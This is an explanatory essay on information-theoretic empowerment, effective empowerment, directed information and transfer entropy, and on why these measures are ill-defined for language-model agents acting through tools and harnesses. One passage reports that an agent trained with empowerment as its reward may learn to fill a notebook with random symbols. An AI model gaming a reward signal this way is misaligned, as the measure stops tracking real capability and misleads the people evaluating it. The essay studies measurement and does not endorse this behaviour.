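# Why state-space empowerment is ill-defined for language-model agents that act through text and tools

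## What empowerment and transfer entropy measure, and how a language-model agent works

Empowerment is an information-theoretic measure, in bits, of how much an agent can influence its own future. An agent that can reliably bring about two distinguishable outcomes has one bit of empowerment. With four outcomes it has two bits, and with eight it has three. An agent whose actions all lead to the same outcome has none. *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) proposed empowerment as a utility function for simulated creatures. Designers usually wrote a new utility function for every task, and the paper aimed for one that would work for any body in any world. It summarized the resulting advice as "everything else being equal, keep your options open."

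A language-model agent is a language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, running in a loop. Software executes some of the model's text as actions, such as searching the web, editing files or running programs, and feeds the results back to it. Evaluators want a measure of what an agent can do that does not depend on a hand-made list of tasks. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) proposed empowerment as such a measure in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*. They hypothesized that it tracks general capability, and estimated it from records of agents playing text games, browsing websites and using tools.

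Klyubin and his co-authors first calculated empowerment for an agent on a grid, where the programmer had specified every action, position and rule of movement, but no one has a comparable list of the states of the internet. Whether empowerment has a definite value for an agent that works there depends on which inputs the formula needs and which of them anyone can supply.

### From mutual information to empowerment

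Entropy, $H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$, is the average uncertainty about a random variable $X$ before anyone observes it. A fair coin has one bit, and ten equally likely outcomes have about 3.32. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces the uncertainty about another. For an agent that stands in state $s$, takes an action $A$ and ends up in a later state $S'$, it is

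$$I(A;S'\mid s) = H(S'\mid s) - H(S'\mid A, s).$$

$H(S'\mid s)$ is large when the agent's outcomes vary widely, and $H(S'\mid A,s)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the action is known. If a machine threw the agent to a random spot regardless of its action, both terms would be large and equal, so their difference, the mutual information, would be zero. Zero is the right value because the outcomes vary without the agent influencing them.

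Mutual information depends on how often the agent picks each action. An engineer who rates a telephone line does not want the rating to depend on what callers happen to say, so information theory also has channel capacity, the largest mutual information between input and output that any distribution over inputs achieves. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv treated the world itself as the line. Actions go in at one end, and what the agent later senses comes out at the other. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel:

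$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(A;S'\mid s).$$

Here $s$ is the state the agent starts from, $A$ is its action as a random variable, $p(a)$ is the probability of taking a particular action $a$, and $S'$ is the state that follows. The maximum runs over every way of spreading probability across the available actions. For a horizon of $n$ steps, $A$ stands for a whole sequence of $n$ actions and $S'$ for the state after the last of them. Written out in full, the mutual information is

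$$I(A;S'\mid s) = \sum_a p(a) \sum_{s'} p(s'\mid s,a)\,\log_2 \frac{p(s'\mid s,a)}{\sum_b p(b)\,p(s'\mid s,b)},$$

which brings one more ingredient into view. The transition probabilities $p(s'\mid s,a)$ give the chance of each later state after each action, and everything in the formula except $p(a)$ comes from them.

The probabilities of outcomes given actions have to be probabilities under intervention. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, a survey of early work on the measure, stress that the analyst must be able to set the action and watch what follows, or rule out any common cause of the action and the outcome. Otherwise, an analyst who watched an agent open its umbrella whenever clouds gathered could wrongly conclude that opening umbrellas causes rain.

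### A grid with four moves

An agent on a large square grid can move up, down, left or right, one cell at a time. If it moves into the outer wall, it stays where it was. Every move has one certain result, so $H(S'\mid A,s)$ is zero, and the agent maximizes the mutual information between its action and the next state by making its reachable cells equally likely. Salge and his co-authors derive that empowerment in such a deterministic world is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states within reach.

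Away from the walls, one step can reach 4 cells, so empowerment is $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. Two steps allow 16 sequences of moves but reach only 9 cells, because up-then-left and left-then-up end in the same place and up-then-down returns to the start. Empowerment is then $\log_2 9 = 3.17$ bits. In a corner, two of the four moves hit a wall, so one step can only leave the agent where it is or move it to one of two neighbouring cells. Those 3 outcomes give $\log_2 3 = 1.58$ bits.

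| Start | Steps | Distinct end cells | Empowerment (bits) | Mutual information if every move sequence is equally likely (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open grid | 1 | 4 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Open grid | 2 | 9 | 3.17 | 3.00 |
| Corner | 1 | 3 | 1.58 | 1.50 |
| Corner | 2 | 6 | 2.58 | 2.31 |

The last column falls short of the capacity wherever several sequences share an end cell, because choosing moves at random puts extra probability on that cell. The gap is small here but can be much larger. Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, describe an agent with 100 actions, 99 of which lead to one state and the last to another. Choosing uniformly among them gives less than a tenth of a bit, while the capacity is one bit because the agent can reach either state at will.

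Counting cells doesn't work when the world is noisy, and the standard tool is then the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. It requires the transition probabilities for every action and starts with all actions equally likely. For each action $a$, it computes a score $d(a)$, the inner sum in the long formula above, which measures how much the action's outcomes differ from the average outcome under the current mixture. It then multiplies each action's probability by $2^{d(a)}$ and rescales the probabilities to sum to one, which shifts weight from redundant actions to those with distinctive outcomes. The algorithm repeats these steps until the average score, $\sum_a p(a)\,d(a)$, stops changing. That average is the empowerment.

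In the corner, the algorithm starts by giving each move probability 1/4. Two moves leave the agent in place, so staying put has probability 1/2. Each blocked move therefore scores $\log_2(1/0.5) = 1$, and each free move scores $\log_2(1/0.25) = 2$. Multiplying each move's probability by 2 raised to its score gives 1/2 for each blocked move and 1 for each free one, which rescale to 1/6, 1/6, 1/3 and 1/3. All three outcomes are now equally likely and every move scores $\log_2 3$, so the algorithm reaches 1.58 bits in one round. Harder cases take many rounds. Each round compares every action sequence with every other, so the computation grows with the square of the number of sequences. With four moves and five steps, there are 1,024 sequences.

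Klyubin and his colleagues included a fifth action in their grid, doing nothing. In the open, it raises the one-step value from 2 to 2.32 bits, because the agent can now finish on its starting cell, and the two-step value from 3.17 to 3.70 bits, because the agent can now finish on any of the four adjacent cells. In the corner it adds nothing, since a blocked move already keeps the agent in place. Empowerment therefore depends on the agent's list of actions as well as on the world, and anyone comparing two published values has to check that the lists match.

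### What an agent could do and what it does

Because of the maximum in the formula, empowerment measures an agent's potential influence. An agent in the corner that always steps right has an empowerment of 1.58 bits, even though its actual behaviour carries no information because it never varies. When an observer can only sample an agent's behaviour, effective empowerment is much easier to estimate. Myers and colleagues (2024) gave this name, in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, to the mutual information between actions and future states under the policy the agent actually follows, with no maximisation. They were training a robot to widen a person's options, and they could observe what the person did but not the best policy the person might have followed.

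On-policy mutual information, or effective empowerment, is often loosely called empowerment, but the two should have separate names because empowerment is the channel capacity. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) states that, for a single step, on-policy mutual information can never exceed the capacity and equals it only if the policy is the maximising one. It adds that empowerment depends on the state, the dynamics and the action space, not the policy. A language-model agent that has the password to a production database but never opens it has low effective empowerment over that database, though its empowerment may be large. Anyone judging risk would want to know about this unused access, which effective empowerment can miss.

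Effective empowerment has more than one version. Myers and colleagues pick the future state a random number of steps ahead, with short gaps more likely than long ones, and sum the mutual information over the whole run, weighting later steps less through a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. Song and colleagues choose the future state in the same way but average over the states the agent visits. If every step carried the same information, the discounted sum would be $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the average, or ten times the average at $\gamma = 0.9$. In both versions, the agent's own policy also picks the actions between now and the sampled future state, so changing the policy changes both the channel and its input. Belikov's bound therefore holds only against the capacity of that same channel, and the grid table's value for a fixed sequence of moves is not an upper bound on effective empowerment.

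In the same work, Myers and colleagues link effective empowerment to capability. They prove that, over a long enough horizon, it gives a lower bound on an agent's average reward if goals are uniformly distributed over all states and every state is reachable. Song and colleagues base their hypothesis on this result. Neither of its conditions obviously holds for an office computer, where most possible arrangements of the files are gibberish that no one would want.

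### Feedback, directed information and transfer entropy

Most calculations of empowerment are open-loop, meaning that the agent commits to a sequence of actions and carries it out without observing the results along the way. *AvE* (Du et al., 2020) explicitly defines empowerment this way. A language-model agent works in a closed loop. It reads an error message, for example, and then decides what to try next. Mutual information then can't be read simply as the effect of actions on observations, because observations also affect later actions. *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011), which studies leaks in interactive systems, explains that feedback increases mutual information, so it no longer represents the information that flows from input to output.

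An example that Tsur, Sabag and colleagues (2026), in *Directed Information*, work through fits an agent well. Suppose a tool returns a coin flip at every step and the agent copies each result into its next call. Over $n$ steps the calls and the results share $n-1$ bits of mutual information, although the agent has influenced nothing. Directed information, which James Massey defined in 1990, handles this case correctly. Its purpose is to count only the influence that runs forward in time from one sequence to another, allowing for feedback:

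$$I(X^n \to Y^n) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} I(X^i; Y_i \mid Y^{i-1}).$$

$X^i$ is the first $i$ inputs, $Y_i$ the $i$-th output, and $Y^{i-1}$ all outputs before it. At each step, the formula measures how much information the inputs so far give about the present output beyond what earlier outputs gave. For the copying agent, it gives zero from calls to results and all $n-1$ bits from results to calls. Maximising directed information over every strategy that may react to past outputs gives the capacity of a broad class of channels with feedback, and Salge and his co-authors point to it as the route to closed-loop empowerment. They expected feedback to make little difference in most scenarios, but their scenarios were mostly mazes and simple control problems. The expectation looks doubtful for an agent that learns from an error message which command will work.

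Transfer entropy answers a narrower question. Its purpose is to measure how much one process's past improves the prediction of another's next value, beyond what the other's own past gives:

$$T_{X\to Y} = I(X_{n-k}^{\,n-1};\, Y_n \mid Y_{n-l}^{\,n-1}).$$

The subscripts and superscripts mark the last $k$ values of $X$ and the last $l$ values of $Y$. Thomas Schreiber introduced transfer entropy in 2000, in *Measuring Information Transfer*, for physical and biological time series such as heartbeat and breathing. He found mutual information inadequate, even with a time lag, because it makes two systems with a shared history look as though they are exchanging information. One of his simulations settles into a regular alternation between two states. Neighbouring sites then have one bit of mutual information, but the transfer entropy between them is zero because each site's own past already predicts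 its next value.

Tsur and colleagues show that directed information is the sum, over all steps, of transfer entropy with the full history and a term for the immediate effect of $X_i$ on $Y_i$ within the same step. Whether transfer entropy includes the agent's most direct influence therefore depends on how an analyst numbers the steps. It omits the effect of a tool call on its result if the two count as one step, but includes it if the result counts as the next step. Transfer entropy also involves no maximization. Like effective empowerment, it describes a record of what happened, and *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect* (2008) argues that it measures only correlation in that record.

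### How a language-model agent works

A language model works on tokens, chunks of text about the size of a word or part of one. Given the text so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again. This loop produces only text. A program called the harness turns the model into an agent by executing its actions, storing its memory and controlling when a run ends.

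An agent might be asked to fix a failing test in a software project. The harness first gives the model a text containing the instructions and descriptions of the available tools, such as tools for reading files, editing them and running shell commands. The model generates some reasoning and then a tool call, which is output in a fixed format that names a tool and its arguments, such as the file to open. The harness recognises the format, opens the file and adds its contents to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. It might next generate an edit, then a command that runs the tests, then another edit after the failure message comes back. The growing record of instructions, model output and tool results is the transcript. The model itself ordinarily does not change during the run, so anything it carries from one step to the next is in the transcript or in some memory that the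 harness keeps.

The episode ends when the model gives a final answer without a tool call, when the harness reaches a limit on steps, tokens or time, or when an error or a person stops it. The next episode begins with a fresh transcript, but the project on disk may still contain the edited file. Any email the agent sent or change it pushed to a shared server also persists.

Song and colleagues fit this loop into the standard framework of reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process. A hidden state $s$ produces a text observation $o$. The agent chooses an action $a$ according to a policy $\pi_{LM}(a \mid s, P)$, where the prompt $P$ may contain instructions, memories and earlier reasoning, and a transition function $T(s'\mid s,a)$ produces the next state. They define empowerment over the hidden states and estimate it from the text. The difference between states and text matters even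 in a toy world, because "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" are two observations of one state, and a program that counts strings would count them as two states. In their text version of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle of disks on three rods, the hidden states are known to be the 81 possible arrangements of the disks. The notation $s$ is the same for an agent on the open web, where no such list of states exists.

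### What the definition has to be given

Computing empowerment requires specifying five things: the actions, the state or sensor at which the channel ends, the transition probabilities, the horizon and the starting state. Jung and colleagues specify all five in their example of a taxi that carries a passenger between four marked stops on a five-by-five grid.

| Input | The taxi | An agent repairing a failing test |
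|---|---|---|
| Actions | Six: four moves, pick up, drop off | Tokens, whole strings or tool calls |
| State or sensor | 500 combinations of taxi position, passenger location and destination | The transcript, the project files or the wider world they touch |
| Transition probabilities | Known, with a 20% chance that a move goes astray | Set by tools, other people and remote services |
| Horizon | Three steps | Anything from one call to long after the episode ends |
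| Starting state | Any of the 500, each with its own value | A fresh transcript, and whatever condition the project and the network are in |

An agent's empowerment can change with the choice of sensor, even when the world and the agent's abilities stay the same. Klyubin and colleagues added a pushable box to their grid. When the agent's sensor reports only its own position, its five-step empowerment is 5.93 bits wherever it stands, the base-2 logarithm of the 61 cells it can reach. When the sensor also reports the box's position, empowerment near the box rises as high as 7.79 bits.

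Empowerment also depends on whether the analyst knows the starting state. For example, a lamp is equally likely to be on or off, and an agent can flip the switch or leave it alone. If the analyst knows whether the lamp is on, the agent has one bit of empowerment. If the analyst first averages over both states, the lamp ends up on half the time whichever action the agent takes, so the agent's empowerment is zero. Salge et al., crediting a 2010 work by Capdepuy, state the general result that averaging the channel over unknown states can lower empowerment but never raise it.

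Du and colleagues explicitly treat the horizon as a setting that the analyst picks, and no value is the natural one. In a three-state example by Jung and colleagues, one state offers the equivalent of 1.71 distinct futures at one step, 2.17 at two and 2.02 at five. That state offers more choice than its neighbour at some horizons and less at others.

### Three ways to be ill-defined

Empowerment can be ill-defined for an agent in the sense that something needed to calculate it is missing. If the rules of the grid don't specify what happens when the agent walks into a wall, the corner has no empowerment value. Someone has to choose a rule, and the resulting value depends partly on that choice.

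It can also mean that the ingredient exists in several versions that give different values. Both sensors in the box-pushing world are reasonable, and each yields an exact answer, so the mistake is to speak of "the" empowerment of the agent. An analyst can fix this by stating which version they chose and comparing only values that rest on the same one, though a reader may still ask why that version is the relevant one for the use at hand.

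Empowerment can also be well defined but impossible to compute in practice by trying every action sequence. An agent with 20 possible calls and a horizon of 10 steps has about ten trillion sequences, too many to try each one even once from the same starting state. Estimates and bounds are the right response to this problem, but they don't solve the other two, because a better estimator cannot settle what the state is. A bound also supports claims in only one direction. For a single step, and ignoring sampling error, on-policy mutual information gives a lower bound on how much influence an agent can have, but it doesn't show how much more the agent could have if it behaved differently.

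## Choosing the set of actions: tokens, strings or tool calls

A language model produces tokens, but the harness acts on only some of the resulting text. To calculate an agent's empowerment, we therefore have to decide what counts as one action, such as a token, a whole message, a tool call, or a program that a tool runs. Suppose a customer-service agent's model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and writes messages of 1,000 tokens. The agent has one tool that can approve or refuse a refund and another that runs programs. Its one-step empowerment has at least five possible values, depending on what we count as an action.

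| Unit of action | Where the analyst reads the outcome | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| One token | The text so far | 16.6 |
| One message of 1,000 tokens | The text so far | About 16,600 |
| One refund call | The refund record | 1 |
| One program of 1,000 tokens | Whether the program ran without error | 1 |
| One program of 1,000 tokens | A file that the program writes | About 16,300 |

The first value is $\log_2 100{,}000$, and the second is a thousand times larger. In the last row, the program uses 20 tokens for the instruction to write a file and 980 for the file's contents.

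The rows differ in how much text counts as a step and in where the analyst reads the outcome. Most of the spread comes from where the outcome is read. If the analyst reads the refund record instead of the text, the figure for the 1,000-token message drops from 16,600 bits to 1.58, because only three outcomes are possible. The message approves the refund, refuses it, or leaves the request undecided because it contains no valid call.

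### Tokens and whole messages

Methods for training language models often treat each token as an action. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes this formulation, in which the state is the text so far. Appending a token is deterministic, so all the randomness lies in the model's choice of token.

If the actions are tokens and the state is the text so far, empowerment is trivial to compute. Each token leads to a different text, so an agent with a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens has 16.6 bits of empowerment at every step, whatever the prompt contains. This value is exact, but it doesn't measure what the agent can do. An untrained network has as much empowerment as the best model with the same vocabulary, and doubling the vocabulary adds one bit per token.

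If an action is a whole message, the number of possible actions grows exponentially with message length. *Entropy-Regularized Token-Level Policy Optimization for Language Agent Reinforcement* (2024) gives this number as the vocabulary size raised to the power of the length. The paper's training method splits the choice into tokens, which reduces the growth to vocabulary size times length. This smaller number describes the search during training, so its logarithm shouldn't be used as a capacity. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a message length of 1,000 tokens, it is 100 million, or 26.6 bits, but the agent can write $10^{5000}$ different messages.

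The choice of unit also changes how far ahead a given discount reaches. At a discount of 0.9, the future state that Song and colleagues sample lies nine steps ahead on average. Nine tokens are about one short sentence, while nine tool calls may be most of a task. *ArCHer* (2024), a method for training agents over several turns, pads every message to the same length $L$ and uses a discount of $\gamma^{1/L}$ per token, so that a given policy has the same value whether steps are tokens or messages. For messages of 100 tokens, a discount of 0.9 per message becomes 0.9989 per token. *Reinforcing Language Agents via Policy Optimization with Action Decomposition* (2024) shows that discounting the tokens inside a message without such a correction creates a gap between the token-level and message-level values, which grows with the length of the message. Both results concern reward, but the discount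 has the same role in effective empowerment.

### Storage and consequence

An agent can have a very large capacity without affecting anyone. For example, it can write 1,000 tokens to a file and later read them back unchanged. If each of the $10^{5000}$ possible token sequences produced a different file, the capacity would be about 16,600 bits. This is an upper bound, because the file stores only text and different token sequences can spell the same text. Choosing whether to approve or refuse a refund carries only one bit, even though it affects a customer.

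If an agent can do both, its empowerment is the sum of the two. Removing its authority over refunds would lower that total by about 0.006%. Allowing one more token in the file would raise it by 16.6 bits, more than sixteen independent refund decisions would add.

Capacity does not weight outcomes by whether they matter to anyone. Writing text is the easiest way to produce distinguishable outcomes, so the capacity of an agent that can write mostly measures storage. Belikov describes the same failure in training. An agent that has a notebook and receives empowerment as its reward may learn to fill the notebook with random symbols, because that achieves the maximum.

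Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, prove that the distortion has no upper limit. In their example, a robot assists a person who has one of four possible goals and three steps in which to act. The robot can give the person a board of seven switches but block every route to a goal. The person can then flip one switch or none at each step, which gives $3\log_2 8 = 9$ bits. Alternatively, the robot can freeze the switches and open the routes. The person can then reach any of the four goals at any of the three steps, or none of them, which makes 13 possible histories and 3.70 bits. A robot that maximised the person's empowerment would choose the switches, and the gap grows without limit as the board and the horizon grow. The example measures a person's influence, but a scratch file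 inflates a language-model agent's empowerment in much the same way.

Files belong in the analysis because text often has consequences. A 1,000-token file might be working malware or a letter to a court. But the capacity is the same 16,600 bits even if nobody ever opens the file, so measuring consequences requires more than the file's contents. The analyst has to follow what other people and programs do with it.

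### Equivalent actions

Jung and colleagues give an example in which 99 of 100 actions lead to the same outcome, and paraphrases create the same situation for a language agent. Suppose the agent can choose among 99 differently worded refusals and one approval. If it chooses uniformly, the mutual information between its action and the outcome is 0.08 bits, and with 999 refusals it falls to 0.01 bits. The capacity is one bit in both cases, which the agent reaches by choosing the approval half of the time. An analyst who sampled random texts and calculated the mutual information without maximising it would therefore conclude that the agent loses influence as it gains more ways to say the same thing.

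Capacity handles paraphrases correctly only if the analyst measures an outcome that is the same for all of them. If the outcome is the transcript, each wording produces a different outcome, and the 100 sentences give a capacity of 6.6 bits.

Another option is to merge paraphrases before measuring empowerment. *ARIA* (2025), a method for training language agents, groups messages into a much smaller set of intentions and pools the rewards of messages with equivalent meanings. Merging is harmless when every message in a group has the same distribution of outcomes. Otherwise, it hides some of the agent's influence. For example, a polite refusal and a curt one may mean the same thing, but the customer may appeal only after the curt one.

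In text adventure games, the number of possible strings can far exceed the number of real options. *Interactive Fiction Games* (2019) describes Jericho, a software environment in which agents play these games by typing commands. A typical game has a vocabulary of 700 words, which allows 240 billion four-word strings, or 37.8 bits. Jericho offers about 200 command templates with up to two blanks, which reduces this to about 98 million commands, or 26.5 bits. Both figures are upper limits on one-step empowerment, since *Keep CALM and Explore* (2020) points out that a game admits only a tiny fraction of commands in any given state. In Jericho, an action is valid if the game recognises it and it changes the game's state. Jericho finds valid actions by executing candidates and checking for changes. If a room allows 15 valid commands with 15 different results, one-step empowerment there is four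 bits, because all other strings leave the game unchanged, which is a sixteenth outcome.

As *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) describes, a harness usually parses each output of a language-model agent as a final answer, a tool call or a malformed string. Nearly every random string of tokens is malformed. If the harness returns the same error message each time, all these strings together add one outcome. If the error message quotes the faulty input, each different string adds its own outcome. An agent that invents ten-digit order numbers and sees them repeated in the error message can produce ten billion different errors. These give it 33.2 bits of empowerment, compared with one bit for choosing whether to issue a refund. Song and colleagues found that this can happen in practice, when invalid tool calls raised a measured score.

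### Sampling temperature

Effective empowerment, unlike capacity, depends on how the model happens to choose. Mutual information is symmetric, so Belikov also writes it as

$$I(A;S'\mid s) = H(A\mid s) - H(A\mid S',s),$$

which cannot exceed $H(A\mid s)$, the uncertainty about the action once the state is known. For a deterministic policy, both are zero. An agent that always refuses refunds and an agent that always wires the company's money abroad both score zero.

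This is a practical problem for language models because a single setting, the temperature, controls how random they are. The model gives each candidate token a score $z_i$, and the software draws token $i$ with a probability proportional to $e^{z_i/T}$, where $T$ is the temperature. Low temperatures concentrate the probability on the highest-scoring token, and near zero the choice is practically deterministic. Suppose the refund decision depends on one token, and the model approves 10% of the time at a temperature of 1.

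| Temperature | Chance of approval | Effective empowerment (bits) | Capacity (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 0% | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.2% | 0.10 | 1 |
| 1 | 10% | 0.47 | 1 |
| 2 | 25% | 0.81 | 1 |

The agent has the same authority in every row. Setting the same temperature for two models doesn't make their empowerment values comparable either, because one model may give more probability to its top choices. Skill can also narrow an agent's behaviour. On τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, Song and colleagues found that more capable models made fewer distinct tool calls. The temperature parameter in their algorithm belongs to the estimator and doesn't affect how the agent samples its text.

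A deterministic agent can still score above zero if the analyst's description of the state leaves out something that varies. In Song and colleagues' grid game, the opening instructions name the square the agent should reach, but each observation lists only the positions of the agent and the boxes. Their estimator uses the observations and actions but not the goal. Two runs can therefore pass through the same observed position and continue differently because the evaluator gave them different goals, even if the model never samples at random.

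Ruiz-Serra and colleagues work out how much such variation can contribute. If an agent pursues each goal deterministically, the directed information from its actions to the resulting history equals the information that the history gives about the goal, which is at most $\log_2 N$ bits for $N$ possible goals. An evaluator who gives a deterministic agent one of 100 tasks, always from the same starting state, therefore can't measure more than about 6.6 bits per run, however large the agent's capacity. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues conclude that "maximising directed information and pursuing a goal are opposite activities", because maximising directed information requires randomness, which competent pursuit of a goal tends to remove.

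### Hidden reasoning

Many agents write out some reasoning before each tool call. A provider may hide this text from users, and the harness doesn't execute it. In *Resolving Action Bottleneck*, He, Zhu and colleagues (2026) therefore define actions as operations on the environment, which extracts the marked action from each response and ignores the reasoning around it. They tested models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters in three small puzzle games and a simulated web shop, and found that actions made up 2.6% to 15.3% of the generated text. The lowest figure came from FrozenLake, a grid game with four moves, where about six of the 240 tokens the model generated were actions. At 16.6 bits per token, the whole text could carry about 4,000 bits and the action tokens about 100, so an analyst who counted everything the model wrote would mostly be counting its reasoning.

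Reasoning still affects what the agent does. When Song and colleagues removed the instruction to reason step by step, effective empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the grid game and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi. The rules and available moves stayed the same, so the capacity did too, but the agents used much less of it.

If the state includes the agent's reasoning, effective empowerment can fall almost to zero. For example, once the agent has written that it will refuse the refund, its next call is almost certain, so $H(A\mid s)$ is close to zero. Song and colleagues avoid this by keeping the reasoning in the prompt and conditioning the mutual information on the environment's state alone. An evaluator who sees only the visible part of a transcript averages over the hidden reasoning by default. Two evaluators can therefore get different values from the same runs because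 one sees more of the text.

### Model or model plus harness

*MedicalHarness* (2026), a comparison of harnesses on medical tasks, defines an agent as a model paired with a harness. Under this definition, the harness includes the prompts, tool formats, retry rules, output limits and sampling settings, so the temperature in the refund example is also part of the harness.

The alternative is to treat the model alone as the agent and the harness as part of its world. This makes little difference to capacity if the harness only follows fixed rules, because fixed rules add no choices. It matters when the harness includes a random step, such as a second model call that summarises a long transcript. Variation in the summaries can count towards the agent's influence if the harness is part of the agent, but if the harness is part of the world, that variation is noise in the channel and can only lower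 the capacity.

There is little reason to measure the model alone. Every model with the same vocabulary has the same capacity until the harness reads its text, and what happens after that depends on the harness. If a company changes its harness so that a person decides every refund without looking at the agent's recommendation, the same model's capacity over the refund record falls from one bit to zero.

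Changing the harness can change an agent's task score. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark, under a standardised harness called SEAL and 55.4% under Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness. Song and colleagues found that changing a harness setting can also change empowerment. Letting agents see their responses from the previous three steps raised effective empowerment in the Tower of Hanoi from about 0.3 to 0.4 bits.

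Other comparisons found smaller effects. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) ran each of three models under three harness settings on research and development tasks. The best score from three attempts differed by at most 0.035 between settings, and the ranking of the models never changed. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites another benchmark in which scores varied by 4.9 points across five harnesses with the same model, and by 16.8 points across twelve models with the same harness.

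These results make it reasonable to compare the task scores of models under different harnesses when the gaps are large. They don't carry over to empowerment, because the harness supplies the list of actions. *What Does a Harness Buy?* describes the harness mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model a single tool for running shell commands, and two others, Claude Code and OpenCode, which add specialised file tools. If an analyst counted tool names, the single-tool agent would have one option and therefore zero bits of empowerment, although a shell command can do everything the file tools can.

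### Tool calls as the natural unit

The best argument for treating tool calls as the actions is that the harness executes nothing else. If the analyst measures the outcome outside the transcript, the agent can influence it only through its calls or through replies that people read. Calls are also comparable between models with different vocabularies, the harness can log them, and permissions usually apply to them. He and colleagues provide some empirical support from Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. They compared a fixed reference model's uncertainty about each token with how much the reward varied between runs. The correlation was 0.54 for the action tokens and about zero for the reasoning tokens, which suggests that a run's success depends on the action tokens. However, they tested only one puzzle and one model with 3 billion parameters.

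A set of actions that contains only tool calls leaves out replies to people. A customer-service agent, for example, can talk someone out of a refund without calling any tool. An analyst can include replies by treating each one as a call to a tool that sends messages.

The arguments of tool calls are harder to handle. The web-browsing agents that Song and colleagues tested had 12 commands, such as clicking, scrolling and going back, and choosing among them carries at most 3.6 bits. However, the commands for typing into a field, opening an address and giving a final answer accept free text, which brings back the storage problem. Even a numeric argument can inflate the empowerment value. If the refund tool takes any amount from $0 to $100 in cents, the choice among 10,001 amounts carries up to 13.3 bits, although hardly anyone cares about the difference between $50.00 and $50.01. Grouping the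 amounts into none, partial and full gives 1.6 bits. Each grouping is a judgement about which differences matter, so a published value is hard to interpret unless the grouping is reported too.

Grouping stops working when one tool runs arbitrary code. The argument is then a whole program, so one call can do what would take thousands of calls in a harness with narrower tools. A program of a few dozen tokens could refund every customer in a database, while a 1,000-token program might print a poem. The analyst would need to know which programs are equivalent, but by a classic result in computability theory, no general algorithm can decide whether two programs always behave the same way. A time limit makes the question answerable in principle, but usually only by running the programs.

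The analyst can instead record which files a program changes and which requests it sends at the edge of its sandbox, the isolated environment in which it runs. This counts programs that do the same thing by different means as one action, but it still treats a request to an outside server as one effect, whatever the server does next. Another option is to count the tools and targets that the agent's permissions allow, though this no longer measures channel capacity.

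## Choosing the state: transcript, observations or the world

An analyst who has defined a language-model agent's actions must still choose whether to measure their outcomes in the transcript, the observations or the world. The observations are the tool results and messages the agent receives. The world is whatever the agent can change, including files, databases and other people's inboxes.

Suppose an agent picks one of 16 drafts to email to a customer, and the email tool always returns "sent". The agent has four bits of empowerment over its transcript, which records its choice, but none over its observations, which are the same whichever draft it picks. It has four bits over the customer's inbox and at most one over whether she renews her contract.

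### The transcript contains the action

The harness appends each action $a$ and its result $o$ to the transcript $s$, so the next state is $s' = (s, a, o)$. Anyone who holds $s'$ can read the action straight off it, which makes the remaining uncertainty $H(A\mid S',s)$ zero. The mutual information between the action and the next state is therefore all of $H(A\mid s)$, the uncertainty about the action before the agent acts.

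Empowerment over the transcript is the logarithm of the number of actions, so it does not depend on the tool results or anything else about the world. If two agents have ten tools each, and an engineer disconnects every tool of one agent so that all its calls return the same error, both agents still have $\log_2 10 = 3.32$ bits of empowerment over their transcripts.

Effective empowerment is no better, because it now equals the entropy of the agent's choices and is therefore highest for an agent that calls tools at random.

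A longer horizon doesn't help either, because the action stays in the transcript. A hundred steps later, the transcript still carries all $H(A\mid s)$ bits about the action, unless the harness discards old text. If the harness keeps only the last three steps, the action's wording soon leaves the state, and any remaining information about the action must come through its effects, including what the agent later wrote because of it. The empowerment value then depends on a memory setting that is unrelated to how much the agent can change.

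An analyst can delete the agent's own text from the next state and keep only the tool results. This leaves a record of observations, but the action still appears in it whenever a tool repeats its input, as when a search page prints the query above the results. Learned embeddings, which represent a text's meaning as a list of numbers, may obscure the action's wording without removing it.

### Where the text is the product

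A state made of text makes more sense for a programmer, whose text is also her product. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, trained coding assistants to increase the empowerment of the person using them. The state is the program so far. At each turn the assistant suggests some code, the person accepts or rejects it, and the person then adds text of their own or declares the program finished. The person's effective empowerment and its upper bound are

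$$I(\ell^{H}_{n+1};\ell^{+}\mid \ell_{1:n}) \le H(\ell^{H}_{n+1}\mid \ell_{1:n}).$$

Here $\ell_{1:n}$ is the first $n$ tokens of the program, $\ell^{H}_{n+1}$ is the next token the person would write, and $\ell^{+}$ is the text at a later time. If the later text still contains the token, the two sides are equal, for the same reason that using the transcript as the state yields the entropy of the action.

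Nobody knows a person's true probabilities for the next token, so Ellis and colleagues use a language model's. They estimate the entropy from a single sample, as minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the token the person wrote. This is a rough approximation, as they acknowledge. If one token has a 99% chance and another has 1%, the entropy is 0.08 bits, but the estimate is 0.01 bits if the likely token turns up and 6.64 bits if the other does.

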